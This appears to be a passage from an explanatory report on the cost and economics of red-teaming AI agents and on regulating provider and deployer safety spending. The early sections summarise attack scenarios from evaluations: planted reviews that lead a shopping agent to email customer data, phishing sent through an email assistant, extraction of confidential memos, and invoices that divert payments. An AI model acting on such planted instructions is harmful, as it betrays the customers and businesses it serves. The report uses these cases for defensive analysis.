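In *GreyZone* (November 2026), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues evaluated testing tools on ten open-source agent applications that other people had built, including an email assistant, a banking assistant and software for running an online shop. They wrote 46 scenarios, each with a rule the agent had to keep, a way for the attacker to break it, and limits on what the attacker could see and do. In one scenario, the attacker is a seller who can post product reviews but can't see customers' orders. The attack succeeds if a customer's shopping agent emails that customer's details to the seller.

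Four automated services attempted every scenario three times, for 552 runs in total. A separate program checked whether the harm had happened, for example by looking for customers' data in outgoing email. This check matters because an agent can sound as if it complied when it has done nothing.

| Service | Successful runs, out of 138 | Scenarios with at least one success, out of 46 | Average time per run | Average tokens recorded per run |
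|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 120 seconds | 12,070 |
| Dreadnode | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 68 seconds | 18,400 (estimated) |
| Promptfoo | 35 (25.4%) | 14 | 133 seconds | 18,790 |
| DeepTeam | 29 (21.0%) | 12 | 123 seconds | 19,400 |

At least one service succeeded in 18 scenarios. All four succeeded in 12 of these, and in each of four others only one service succeeded, and only once. A shop that ran just one service would therefore have found at least two-thirds of what all four found together. No service succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving the banking assistant, a smart-home controller or kubectl-ai, an agent that manages servers.

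The results closest to the bicycle shop's situation are mixed. Every attempt to make the email assistant send phishing messages succeeded, and 11 of 12 attempts to extract secrets from its old emails did too. In the online-shop software, every attempt to make a buyer's agent purchase the wrong kind of product succeeded, but all 12 attempts to get an unauthorised refund from the merchant's agent failed.

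The models may explain that contrast as much as the applications do. The email assistant ran on GPT-4.1 mini and the shop's agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models date from 2025 and were old by the time the study appeared. The attacking tools used GPT models because some newer models may refuse to write attacks. Newer models would probably make the agents harder to fool and the attacks more inventive, and the results don't show which effect would be larger.

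The attacks were cheap. Zhou and colleagues calculate that PyRIT's recorded tokens cost about half a cent to two cents a run at GPT-4.1 mini's prices, so all 138 of its runs would cost less than $3. This excludes the agents' tokens and the researchers' labour. For each application, the researchers built a local copy and a way to restore it between runs. One copy needed a simulated stock-trading account and another needed a substitute for Gmail. They also had to define what counted as a violation in each of the 46 scenarios. They don't estimate the cost of that labour, but it must have been far more than the cost of the attacks.

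### Why a failed attack proves little

Nobody knows how many of the other 28 scenarios an attacker could win, so we cannot conclude that the tools missed 28 flaws or that those applications are safe. In one banking run, a fraudulent invoice was supposed to divert a customer's payment. The assistant selected the attacker as the payee, then asked the customer to confirm, as its instructions required. The test ended there and counted as a failure for the attacker, although a customer who confirmed without reading would have lost the money.

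Luck also affects what a test finds. In one scenario, an office assistant must not reveal a confidential memo. Promptfoo failed to extract the memo in any of the three scored runs, but it obtained every protected detail in another run, which Zhou and colleagues present as a case study.

Suppose 2% of attempts to subvert an agent succeed, as in the earlier illustration. Three attempts would all fail 94% of the time (0.98³ ≈ 0.94). A tester would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, while a criminal who made 500 attempts could expect ten successes. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* therefore advises testers to run each attack many times and report the risk as a probability. At GreyZone's prices, the tool's share of the cost of 150 attempts would be about $3 at most.

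Repeating a test won't find an attack that the tester never thought of. GreyZone also allowed only one planted text per attempt when the attack came through outside material such as an invoice, but a fraudster can send the bicycle shop a different email every hour.

### The work that still needs people

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 exercises by Microsoft's AI red team. The team, which also created PyRIT, recommends automation because it lets testers try far more attacks and repeat them. But people still had to decide which risks mattered for each product, judge answers in specialist fields such as medicine, notice problems in other languages and cultures, and assess how a chatbot treated someone in distress.

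Some of the flaws were outside the model. In a video-processing product, the team found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. A tool that only sends prompts to a chatbot would probably have missed it.

The Microsoft account covers work up to 2024, and AI has since taken over more of the job. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), also from Microsoft, describes a coding agent that writes attack programs, studies why they failed and revises them without asking a person. Designing attacks may therefore need fewer experts than before, but judging the results has been harder to automate.

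Testing medical AI can take a lot of expert work even when the computing bill is small. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, used AI agents to test 15 models for four kinds of failure. Computing costs were about $5 for 81 privacy scenarios, $10 for 415 questions about bias, $8 to $12 for 100 altered exam questions, and $10 to $15 for a test of false medical claims. On average, the models complied with 86% of requests that would have breached privacy rules, even before the testers tried to trick them.

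None of those prices covers the doctors' time. Clinicians wrote 111 of the bias questions, and physicians checked samples of the altered questions and of the AI judges' decisions. The privacy judge's decisions matched the physicians' 93% of the time, but the detector for false medical claims was right in only 82% of cases.

The bicycle shop's owner knows what a proper refund looks like, so they can supply some of the expertise needed. But someone still has to turn that knowledge into rules a tool can check, and recognise when a strange result comes from a flaw in the test. AI agents can probably help with this now, although a shop that can't check the agent it already has may struggle to check a second one.

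### Which costs a fund can share

AutoRISE gives unusually clear figures for the costs of developing and reusing attacks. Its attacks are designed to make chatbots give harmful answers, not to make agents misuse their tools, so only its cost figures are useful here. Developing two sets of 200 attacks took about 15 hours and $116 in charges for using AI models. Trying the attacks on each further model cost $1 to $3. If the average is $2, testing *n* further models costs $116/*n* + $2 per model, including development, which is $118 for one model and $3.16 each for a hundred.

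A common fund or a provider could pay the $116 and share the attacks for free, but most of a shop's testing expense is for other things. The table uses invented figures to show what a shop would spend on four tests in the first year.

| Cost | How often it arises | One shop testing alone | Each of 10,000 shops sharing an attack library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing and updating attacks | Once a year for everyone | $100,000 | $10 |
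| Connecting the test to the shop's agent | Once per shop | $400 | $400 |
| Running the attacks | Every test | $200 | $200 |
| Reading results and making repairs | Every test | $600 | $600 |
| Total | | $101,200 | $1,210 |

Sharing the library makes testing possible, but once 10,000 shops share it, a fund that pays for it saves each shop only another $10. Sharing the work of connecting the tests to the shops' software would save more. If 2,000 shops use the same help-desk software, someone could connect the tests to it once for $20,000, or $10 per shop instead of $400. That would lower the total to $820 per shop.

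GreyZone used the same principle. Connecting each of four services separately to each of ten applications would take 40 connections. Zhou and colleagues gave every application a common kind of interface, so they needed about 14, one for each application and one for each service.

The remaining $800 recurs every year at every shop, so a fund that paid it would face the same growing bill as one that subsidised individual tests. Central funding is most cost-effective when spent on attacks and connections.

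### How much is worth spending

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a well-known limit on security spending in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, a firm's expected loss is the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Spending on security lowers that chance, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should stop when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

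Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves relating spending to risk. In one of them, every extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. After the firm spends *z*, its expected loss is *E*e^(−*kz*), where a larger *k* means that security money works better. The firm minimises the sum of its spending and its remaining loss:

*z* + *E*e^(−*kz*)

The best amount to spend is ln(*kE*)/*k*, or nothing if *kE* is below 1. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*kE*)/(*kE*), which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. The share is small when security works badly, because little of it is worth buying, and also when it works very well, because a small amount is enough. The same limit holds for the other family of curves.

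A shop with an expected loss of $3,000 a year should therefore spend at most about $1,100 on testing. This rules out a $5,000 test, which costs more than the entire loss, but the limit is more useful for prices between $1,100 and $3,000. Astra's $1,999 subscription, for example, costs less than the expected loss but is still over the limit. The automated programme in the table is within the limit if the shops share the connection, at $820, but not if each shop pays for its own, at $1,210. In later years, a shop with its own connection would pay only $810.

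A programme that costs less than the limit is not necessarily worth buying. The $820 programme would have to prevent more than $820 of losses, which is over a quarter of the total. The limit also covers everything else the shop spends to reduce the same loss, including staff time spent approving refunds.

The model describes a single firm that makes one decision and cares only about average losses. It assumes attackers don't respond by moving to an easier target. The 37% limit also doesn't hold for every curve. In 2006 Jan Willemson found a curve that fits the model's general assumptions but justifies spending half of the expected loss, and showed that slightly looser assumptions could justify spending nearly all of it. In 2012 Yuliy Baryshnikov proved that the limit holds for a broad class of curves.

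An all-or-nothing purchase can also exceed the limit. In the earlier illustration, the $5,000 test cost 71% of the $7,000 in losses it prevented, but it was still worthwhile for the shop and its customers together.

The shop's own calculation leaves out the customers' $4,000 share of those losses. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model in 2015 to include harm to outsiders, and found that counting this harm raises the most a firm should spend by no more than 37% of the harm. For the bicycle shop, this adds almost $1,500 and brings the ceiling to about $2,600. That would cover Astra's subscription, but the shop has a reason to spend the extra money only if it is held responsible for its customers' losses.

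### When computing gets cheaper

The cost of attack runs depends heavily on the price of tokens. Netguru assumed $10 per million, while Zhou and colleagues cite $0.40 to $1.60 for GPT-4.1 mini. At those lower rates, a full run that Netguru priced at $630 would cost between $25 and $101, if a model that cheap could do the work.

Cheaper tokens would reduce the shop's total bill less. If the computing in the invented $820 programme became 90% cheaper, the $200 for attack runs would fall to $20 and the total to $640. The shop would still pay $600 for someone to read the results and make repairs. But it could afford to run the attacks after every change to its agent, instead of four times a year, and call someone in only when a result looked worse than before.

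Cheaper computing helps criminals more than defenders because computing makes up a larger share of criminals' costs. Criminals don't need to build a safe copy of the agent, repair anything, or hire an expert to interpret the results, since they know an attack worked when the money arrives. Cheaper attacks make small shops worth targeting and small refunds worth stealing.

More attacks would raise both the shop's expected loss and the amount worth spending on security. If the loss tripled to $9,000, the Gordon–Loeb ceiling would rise to about $3,300. But Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm sometimes does better by spending less on its most vulnerable systems, because they are too expensive to protect. If almost any fraudster can fool the agent, the owner might do better to remove its power to pay refunds than to keep testing it.

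Microsoft's red team argues that defenders should aim to make an attack cost more than it yields. This is harder when attempts are cheap and a defence only lowers the chance that each one succeeds, because the attacker can try more often. A daily limit on the total refunds an agent can pay is less vulnerable to repeated attempts, provided that the payment software enforces it. If the limit is $400, the shop can lose no more than $400 a day in refunds, however many emails the fraudster sends.

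## Whether charging one party makes the other test less

The Gordon–Loeb model describes one firm deciding alone, but the safety of the bicycle shop's agent depends on the provider's spending as well as the shop's. If a law puts more of the burden on one of them, the other may test less. Economists model such problems as games, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Two recent games about AI differ on whether a safety rule for deployers can make products less safe.

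### Three ways to share a defence

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) showed that free-riding takes different forms depending on how people's efforts combine. City walls illustrate three cases. Under "total effort", the strength of the city's one wall depends on the builders' combined work. Under "weakest link", the enemy climbs over the lowest stretch of wall, so extra height elsewhere is useless. Under "best shot", the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

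AI products have flaws of all three types. A model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in email is mostly a total-effort problem. The provider can train the model to resist and the shop can filter its email, and either makes an attack less likely to succeed. Holes in separate layers create a weakest-link problem. If the shop's payment software will refund any order to any card, a fraudster can exploit that however well the provider has trained the model. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) likewise says that the defender of a computer network must secure every point of attack, because the attacker needs only one. Searching for flaws in a shared connector is a best-shot problem. Once one tester has found a flaw and the maintainers have fixed it, nobody gains from finding it again.

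Suppose a successful attack would cost the provider $8,000 in lost business and the shop $3,000 (invented figures). Either can buy security work at $1,000 a unit, and *x* units cut the chance of a successful attack to e^(−*x*). Each unit therefore removes about 63% of the remaining risk. A party that could lose *v* thousand dollars does best to buy ln(*v*) units, because any further work would cost more than the expected losses it prevents. The provider therefore wants about 2.1 units and the shop about 1.1.

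If total effort matters, the provider buys 2.1 units and the shop buys none, since it already has more protection than it would have paid for. The attack then succeeds 12.5% of the time. The provider buys too little because it ignores the shop's losses. Counting both parties' losses, they should buy 2.4 units in total, which would lower the chance to 9%. If the weakest link matters, the provider gains nothing by buying more than the shop, so both stop at 1.1 units and the attack succeeds a third of the time. In the best-shot case, one party again makes all the effort, and Varian expects it to be the one with more to gain relative to its costs.

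These results assume that the parties choose at the same time, but a provider releases its model before the shop builds on it. In the total-effort case, this lets the provider leave the work to the shop. If the provider does nothing, the shop will buy 1.1 units to protect itself, and the provider's expected loss will be about $2,670. Doing the work itself would cost the provider about $3,080, including remaining losses. The provider therefore does nothing, and the chance of a successful attack rises from 12.5% to 33%. Varian proved that when total effort matters, a system is never more reliable if the parties act in turn than if they act at the same time, and is sometimes less reliable.

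With weakest-link flaws, more testing by one party leads the other to test more too, which is the opposite of the usual worry that the other will relax. If a subsidy persuades the shop to buy 1.5 units of testing instead of 1.1, the provider will match it, because the provider's extra work now has some effect.

The type of flaw also affects who should pay. For total effort, Varian found that charging everyone's losses to the least-cost avoider is enough. This fails for the weakest link, because if the provider had to compensate the shop in full, the shop would have no reason to fix its payment software, and the fraudster would keep exploiting it. Varian's solution is to hold each party to a standard of care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, warning that where several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that spares one of them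 gives that party a reason to underinvest.

### A weak rule that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a provider that moves first and a deployer that moves second. In the simplest version of their game, the provider builds a model with safety level β₀ and the deployer raises it to β₁. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue *r*. The provider receives a share δ of the revenue and the deployer receives the rest. Each party's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so a second unit costs more than the first. Their profits are:

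Provider: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

Deployer: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The coefficients *c*₀ and *c*₁ reflect how expensive safety is for each party. Solving the game starts with the deployer, which moves last. It adds safety until the cost of a little more equals its share of the extra revenue, which happens at (1 − δ)*r*/2*c*₁. This amount doesn't depend on what the provider supplied. The provider therefore knows that each unit it supplies will raise final safety by a full unit, and it supplies δ*r*/2*c*₀.

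Suppose *r* is 4, the parties split revenue equally, and both cost coefficients are 1 (invented figures). The provider supplies a safety level of 1 and the deployer raises it to 2. Each party receives 4 and spends 1, for a profit of 3.

Now suppose a law requires deployers to sell products with safety of at least 1.8, a standard the product already meets. The provider knows that the deployer must reach 1.8 even if it receives a model with no safety. If the provider contributes no safety, it still collects half the revenue, and its profit rises to 3.6. The deployer also receives 3.6 but spends 1.8², or 3.24, which leaves it with 0.36. That is better than quitting, so it complies. The law reduces safety from 2 to 1.8 and eliminates most of the deployer's profit.

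In this example, a floor on the deployer alone lowers safety if it lies between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the provider would earn less than 3 by supplying nothing, so its behavior doesn't change. A floor above 2 raises safety, but at the deployer's expense. At 2.2, the provider supplies only about 0.1, just enough to stop the deployer from quitting, and the deployer makes no profit.

Regulators can avoid this by setting a minimum safety level for each party. Suppose they require 1.1 from the provider and 2.2 in the final product. Each party then adds 1.1 at a cost of 1.21 and receives 4.4 in revenue. Safety rises to 2.2 and each party's profit to 3.19. Profits rise because each firm had been stopping too early. It paid the full cost of its own work but received only half of the resulting revenue.

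The firms could not reliably get the same result by promising each other to do more. Once the provider had supplied 1.1, the deployer would make 3.20 by adding only 1, compared with 3.19 by keeping its promise. A legal floor rules out that choice. Higher floors can raise profits further, with floors of 2 and 4 bringing both firms' profits to 4, but floors of 4 and 8 would reduce both to zero.

Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both parties in this simple game receive part of the revenue, some weak floor on the deployer backfires. They also proved that slightly higher floors for both parties can always benefit both. When they solved nearly 50,000 versions in which the firms also invest in performance, they again found floors on the deployer that backfired, just below the unregulated level.

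The worked example keeps the revenue split fixed, which suits a bicycle shop that has to accept a standard contract. The paper also considers the case where the parties bargain over the split after the regulator announces the rule but before anyone invests. The rule can still lower safety in that case. In one of the paper's examples, safety without regulation is 0.5 and the floor is 0.49. The parties agree to give the provider about 88% of the revenue, and the provider supplies half of the safety, but final safety falls to 0.49.

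### Competing deployers with a safety target

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfiring. It describes one provider serving several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider invests in safety first and then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers then decide how much safety to add before competing for customers. Only the deployers bear the losses from accidents, through penalties or damaged reputations, but the provider can charge more for a model that saves them money.

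Tsoy measures investment by the amount of safety-training data each party collects, and lists red-teaming as one way to collect it. If the provider invests *n* and a deployer invests *k*, the safety of that deployer's product is *k* + *n*^ρ. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, is transferability, or how useful the provider's general data is for the deployer's particular job. The provider's *n* starts at 1, which represents the model's safety before any extra work.

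Each deployer chooses *k* to minimise the sum of its accident costs and its spending on data:

*Ab*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β + λ*k*

A larger *b* means that the accidents better training could prevent are more expensive, and *A* measures how strongly a deployer's costs affect its profit. A larger β means that data prevents accidents faster, and λ is the price of a unit of data. The solution is:

*k* = *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ, or 0 if that is negative, where *k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

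The deployer has a target for total safety, *k*ₘ, and buys whatever the provider hasn't supplied. Up to that target, the deployer buys one fewer unit of safety for each extra unit the provider supplies, so the total stays the same. If the provider goes beyond the target, the deployer buys nothing and total safety rises. Deployers therefore cut back when the provider spends more, but never by enough to reduce total safety.

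The provider's investment depends on how it charges. With a flat subscription fee, and as long as deployers also invest, it chooses:

*n* = (*m*φρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

In this formula *m* is the number of deployers, φ is the provider's bargaining power, and λₚ is the price the provider pays for data. The provider invests more when there are more deployers, because the same work helps them all. If the provider's work alone would exceed the target, that work no longer saves deployers any spending and only prevents accidents. The provider then chooses *n* = (*m*φρβ*bA*/λₚ)^(1/(1+ρβ)). In either case it invests at least the baseline of 1.

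Suppose there are ten deployers, data costs the provider and the deployers 1 per unit, transferability is 0.5 and the provider has half the bargaining power. The provider invests (10 × 0.5 × 0.5)², or 6.25. It stops there because a little more investment would save the deployers twice what it cost, but the provider would recover only half of that saving through its fees. For the industry as a whole, further investment pays for itself until the provider's investment reaches 25.

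The shortfall arises because the provider negotiates the fees after it has already spent the money. The deployers would together be willing to pay for more safety, but each bargains separately over a model that already exists. Pay-per-use fees make the shortfall worse, because a higher price per use also reduces deployers' sales. If the deployers sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the provider's investment falls from 6.25 to about 4.1.

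As long as deployers are also investing, the provider's shortfall wastes money but doesn't make products less safe. If the deployers' target is 8, a provider investment of 6.25 contributes √6.25, or 2.5, to each product, and each deployer adds 5.5. If the provider instead invested 25, it would contribute 5 to each product and each deployer would add 3. Safety would be 8 in both cases, but the total bill would fall from 60.25 to 54, since the first unit of *n* is free.

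Minimum standards don't make either party invest less in this model. A floor of 7 on the final product changes nothing, because the deployers already reach 8. A floor of 9 makes each deployer add 6.5 instead of 5.5, and the provider still invests 6.25. But very strict standards might lead deployers to stop using the provider's AI model, or the provider to leave the market.

### Why the two models disagree

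Tsoy attributes the backfiring in Laufer and colleagues' game to its simplified costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. How the provider is paid seems to matter most. In that game, the provider receives a share of revenue, and revenue depends only on final safety. Once the law fixes final safety at 1.8, the provider gains nothing by saving the deployer work. In Tsoy's model, the deployer can pay a higher fee if it spends less on safety, so the provider still has a reason to help.

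Changing only the payment in the earlier example removes the backfiring. Revenue is still 4 per unit and the costs are the same, but the parties now negotiate a fee after the provider has invested. The fee gives the provider half of the revenue left after the deployer has paid for its own safety work. The provider still supplies 1. The deployer adds 2 instead of 1, because it keeps all the extra revenue once it has agreed the fee. Safety is now 3, and no floor below 3 changes either party's choice. At a floor of 2.7, for example, a provider that supplied nothing would earn about 1.8, compared with 3 if it supplied 1.

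The bicycle shop doesn't pay in quite either of these ways. Laufer and colleagues' fixed share resembles an app store's commission on sales, while the shop pays for what it uses. Unlike Tsoy's deployers, the shop also can't negotiate. But a provider can raise its list price when it releases a safer model, and shops might pay more if the model saved them money on their own safeguards. They would need to know which model is safer, perhaps from the published comparisons that a common fund could pay for.

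Both models also assume that safety depends on the total work done by the provider and the deployer, as in Varian's total-effort case. This assumption is reasonable for attacks that hide instructions in email, but neither model can represent a flaw such as payment software that sends refunds to any card, which the provider could not fix however much it spent.

### Subsidies, fines and audits

The table applies six policies to the two worked examples, which start from safety levels of 2 and 8. Laufer and colleagues don't analyse subsidies or fines that vary with safety, so those entries extend their formulas. Tsoy's figures assume that β is 1.

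| Policy | Safety in Laufer and colleagues' game (from 2) | Safety in Tsoy's model (from 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Halve deployers' safety costs | 3, and the provider supplies as much as before | 11.3, although the provider's investment falls from 6.25 to 1.56 |
| Halve the provider's safety costs | 3, and the deployer adds as much as before | 8, because each deployer adds 3 instead of 5.5 |
| Fine deployers more for less safe products | 2.5, if each unit of safety lowers the fine by 1 | 11.3, if the fines double preventable accident costs |
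| Set a floor for deployers 10% below the present level | 1.8, because the provider supplies nothing | 8, with no change |
| Set a floor for deployers 10% above the present level | 2.2, but the deployer makes no profit | 8.8, and the provider invests as much as before |
| Make the provider invest 10% more | 2.1 | 8, because deployers cut back slightly |

Subsidising deployers raises safety in both models. In Tsoy's model, the provider cuts its investment by three quarters, because its work saves deployers less when their data is cheaper. The deployers' extra effort more than makes up for this cut. In Tsoy's example, subsidising the provider saves money but doesn't raise safety, unless the subsidy is large enough for the provider to exceed the deployers' target on its own.

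A third model, from *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025), suggests that subsidies don't always help consumers. It has one provider and two competing deployers that fine-tune the provider's AI model. Subsidising computing benefits consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap, so a subsidy that once did nothing for consumers may start to help them as computing costs fall. The paper models the quality of AI products in general, so this result may not apply to safety.

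Fines that vary with safety don't backfire in either example. They give the deployer no fixed level at which to stop, and the provider invests as much as before. Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only transferred part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider, neither side would change its investment, because the provider would raise its fees to match. As with Coase's rancher and neighbour, the two sides would bargain their way to the same outcome whoever was liable. But this version of the model has them negotiate how much safety work the deployer will do as well as the fee, and no provider would negotiate like that with a twelve-person shop.

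An audit of the provider can save money without making products safer. In Tsoy's example, a rule requiring the provider to invest 25 would cut the industry's total costs but leave every product's safety at 8. Safety would rise only if the required investment exceeded 64. The provider would be worse off under the rule, because it would spend 18.75 more and recover only 12.5 in higher fees.

### Attackers, outsiders and inspectors

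In both models, more spending means fewer accidents, but neither includes attackers who choose their targets. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) analyses a "weakest target" game, in which attackers hit only the least protected firms. In nearly every version, defenders spend more than would be best for them as a group, because each tries to stay just ahead of the least protected. If AI fraudsters choose targets this way, subsidising tests for half the bicycle shops might only divert attacks to the other half. A study of only the subsidised shops would then exaggerate the benefit.

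Attackers may also try less hard when defence gets cheaper. In *Blue versus Red* (Fultz and Grossklags, 2009), attackers choose how many firms to attack and how forcefully, and risk a penalty if caught. With one attacker and one defender, the game can settle at a point where the force of the attack is proportional to the cost of protection. A subsidy that halved that cost would then have the extra benefit of halving the force. But this result depends on attackers fearing punishment, and a fraudster in another country may not fear it.

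Varian's short analysis of adversaries is less encouraging. The outcome depends on which side has the lower cost relative to what it stands to gain or lose. If the defender's relative cost is lower, the attacker gives up. Otherwise, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to do everything it can to stop it. AI that makes attacks cheaper makes the second outcome more likely, and a small subsidy for testing might not be enough to offset that.

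Both papers leave harm to outsiders out of their main analysis. Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes firms' profits and what consumers gain from the products, but not the direct harm they suffer in accidents. When an appendix adds that harm, the best level of investment can rise or fall. Safer products cause fewer accidents, but they also cost deployers less, so deployers sell more of them, and some risk remains however much the model is trained.

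For the bicycle shop, the first effect is probably stronger, because testing could prevent most of the harm. In the earlier invented example, a test would save the shop $3,000 and its customers $4,000. If a fine made the shop bear all $7,000, its target in Tsoy's formula would rise by about half.

Deployers also differ far more than the main results in either paper allow. Laufer and colleagues give an example with three deployers whose costs and revenues differ. A safety floor on the deployers alone makes the least safe product safer but the other two less safe, and total safety falls. Adding a floor for the provider prevents this. Tsoy's appendix on unequal deployers gives clear answers only when all of them add safety or none do. With thousands of different deployers, any single floor is likely to be slightly below what some of them already achieve, and Laufer and colleagues predict that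 a floor set at that level will backfire.

Finally, both models assume that firms obey the rules. Suppose a shop sees no benefit from the $820 testing programme described earlier, and an inspector visits 1% of shops each year. The fine would have to exceed $82,000 to make the programme worth buying, but the shop has only $40,000 in assets. Inspecting a handful of providers is much more practical.

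Weak enforcement could also make backfiring worse. If the provider in Laufer and colleagues' example expected the deployer to meet the floor of 1.8, it would invest nothing. If the deployer then ignored the law, it would invest only 1, and safety would be half its unregulated level. The provider would eventually notice and start investing again, but customers would be less safe until it did.

### Data that could decide between the models

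The models differ most clearly on what deployers do when a provider improves its model and the law stays the same. Deployers add as much safety as before in Laufer and colleagues' game, but in Tsoy's they cut back by as much as the provider adds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro resisted many attacks that had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so researchers could ask whether customers who switched to it raised their agents' refund limits, dropped approval steps or ran fewer tests. Cloud companies' records could at least show how many customers turned off optional security checks.

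Prices would provide a second test. If providers can charge more for a safer but otherwise similar AI model, they have the incentive that prevents backfiring in Tsoy's model. If they can't, Laufer and colleagues' warning about rules that apply only to deployers becomes more serious.

Researchers could offer half-price tests to randomly chosen shops and measure how much more those shops test than the others. They should also count attacks on the other shops, in case criminals move on to them. But the researchers would learn little about the provider, which builds the same model for both groups.

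To learn how providers respond, researchers would need to compare different markets. The EU's high-risk duties, for example, will apply to recruitment systems eight months before they apply to medical devices. If providers cut safety work on recruitment systems first, that would support Laufer and colleagues. Providers would have to disclose safety spending by type of use, and even then the evidence would be weak because there are so few large providers.

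Real people may not behave as either model predicts. *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, reports a small pilot laboratory experiment in which participants played such a game. The players tried different choices and rarely converged. An office manager who sets a refund limit between other jobs may not know that the provider has released a safer model, so may not cut back in response.
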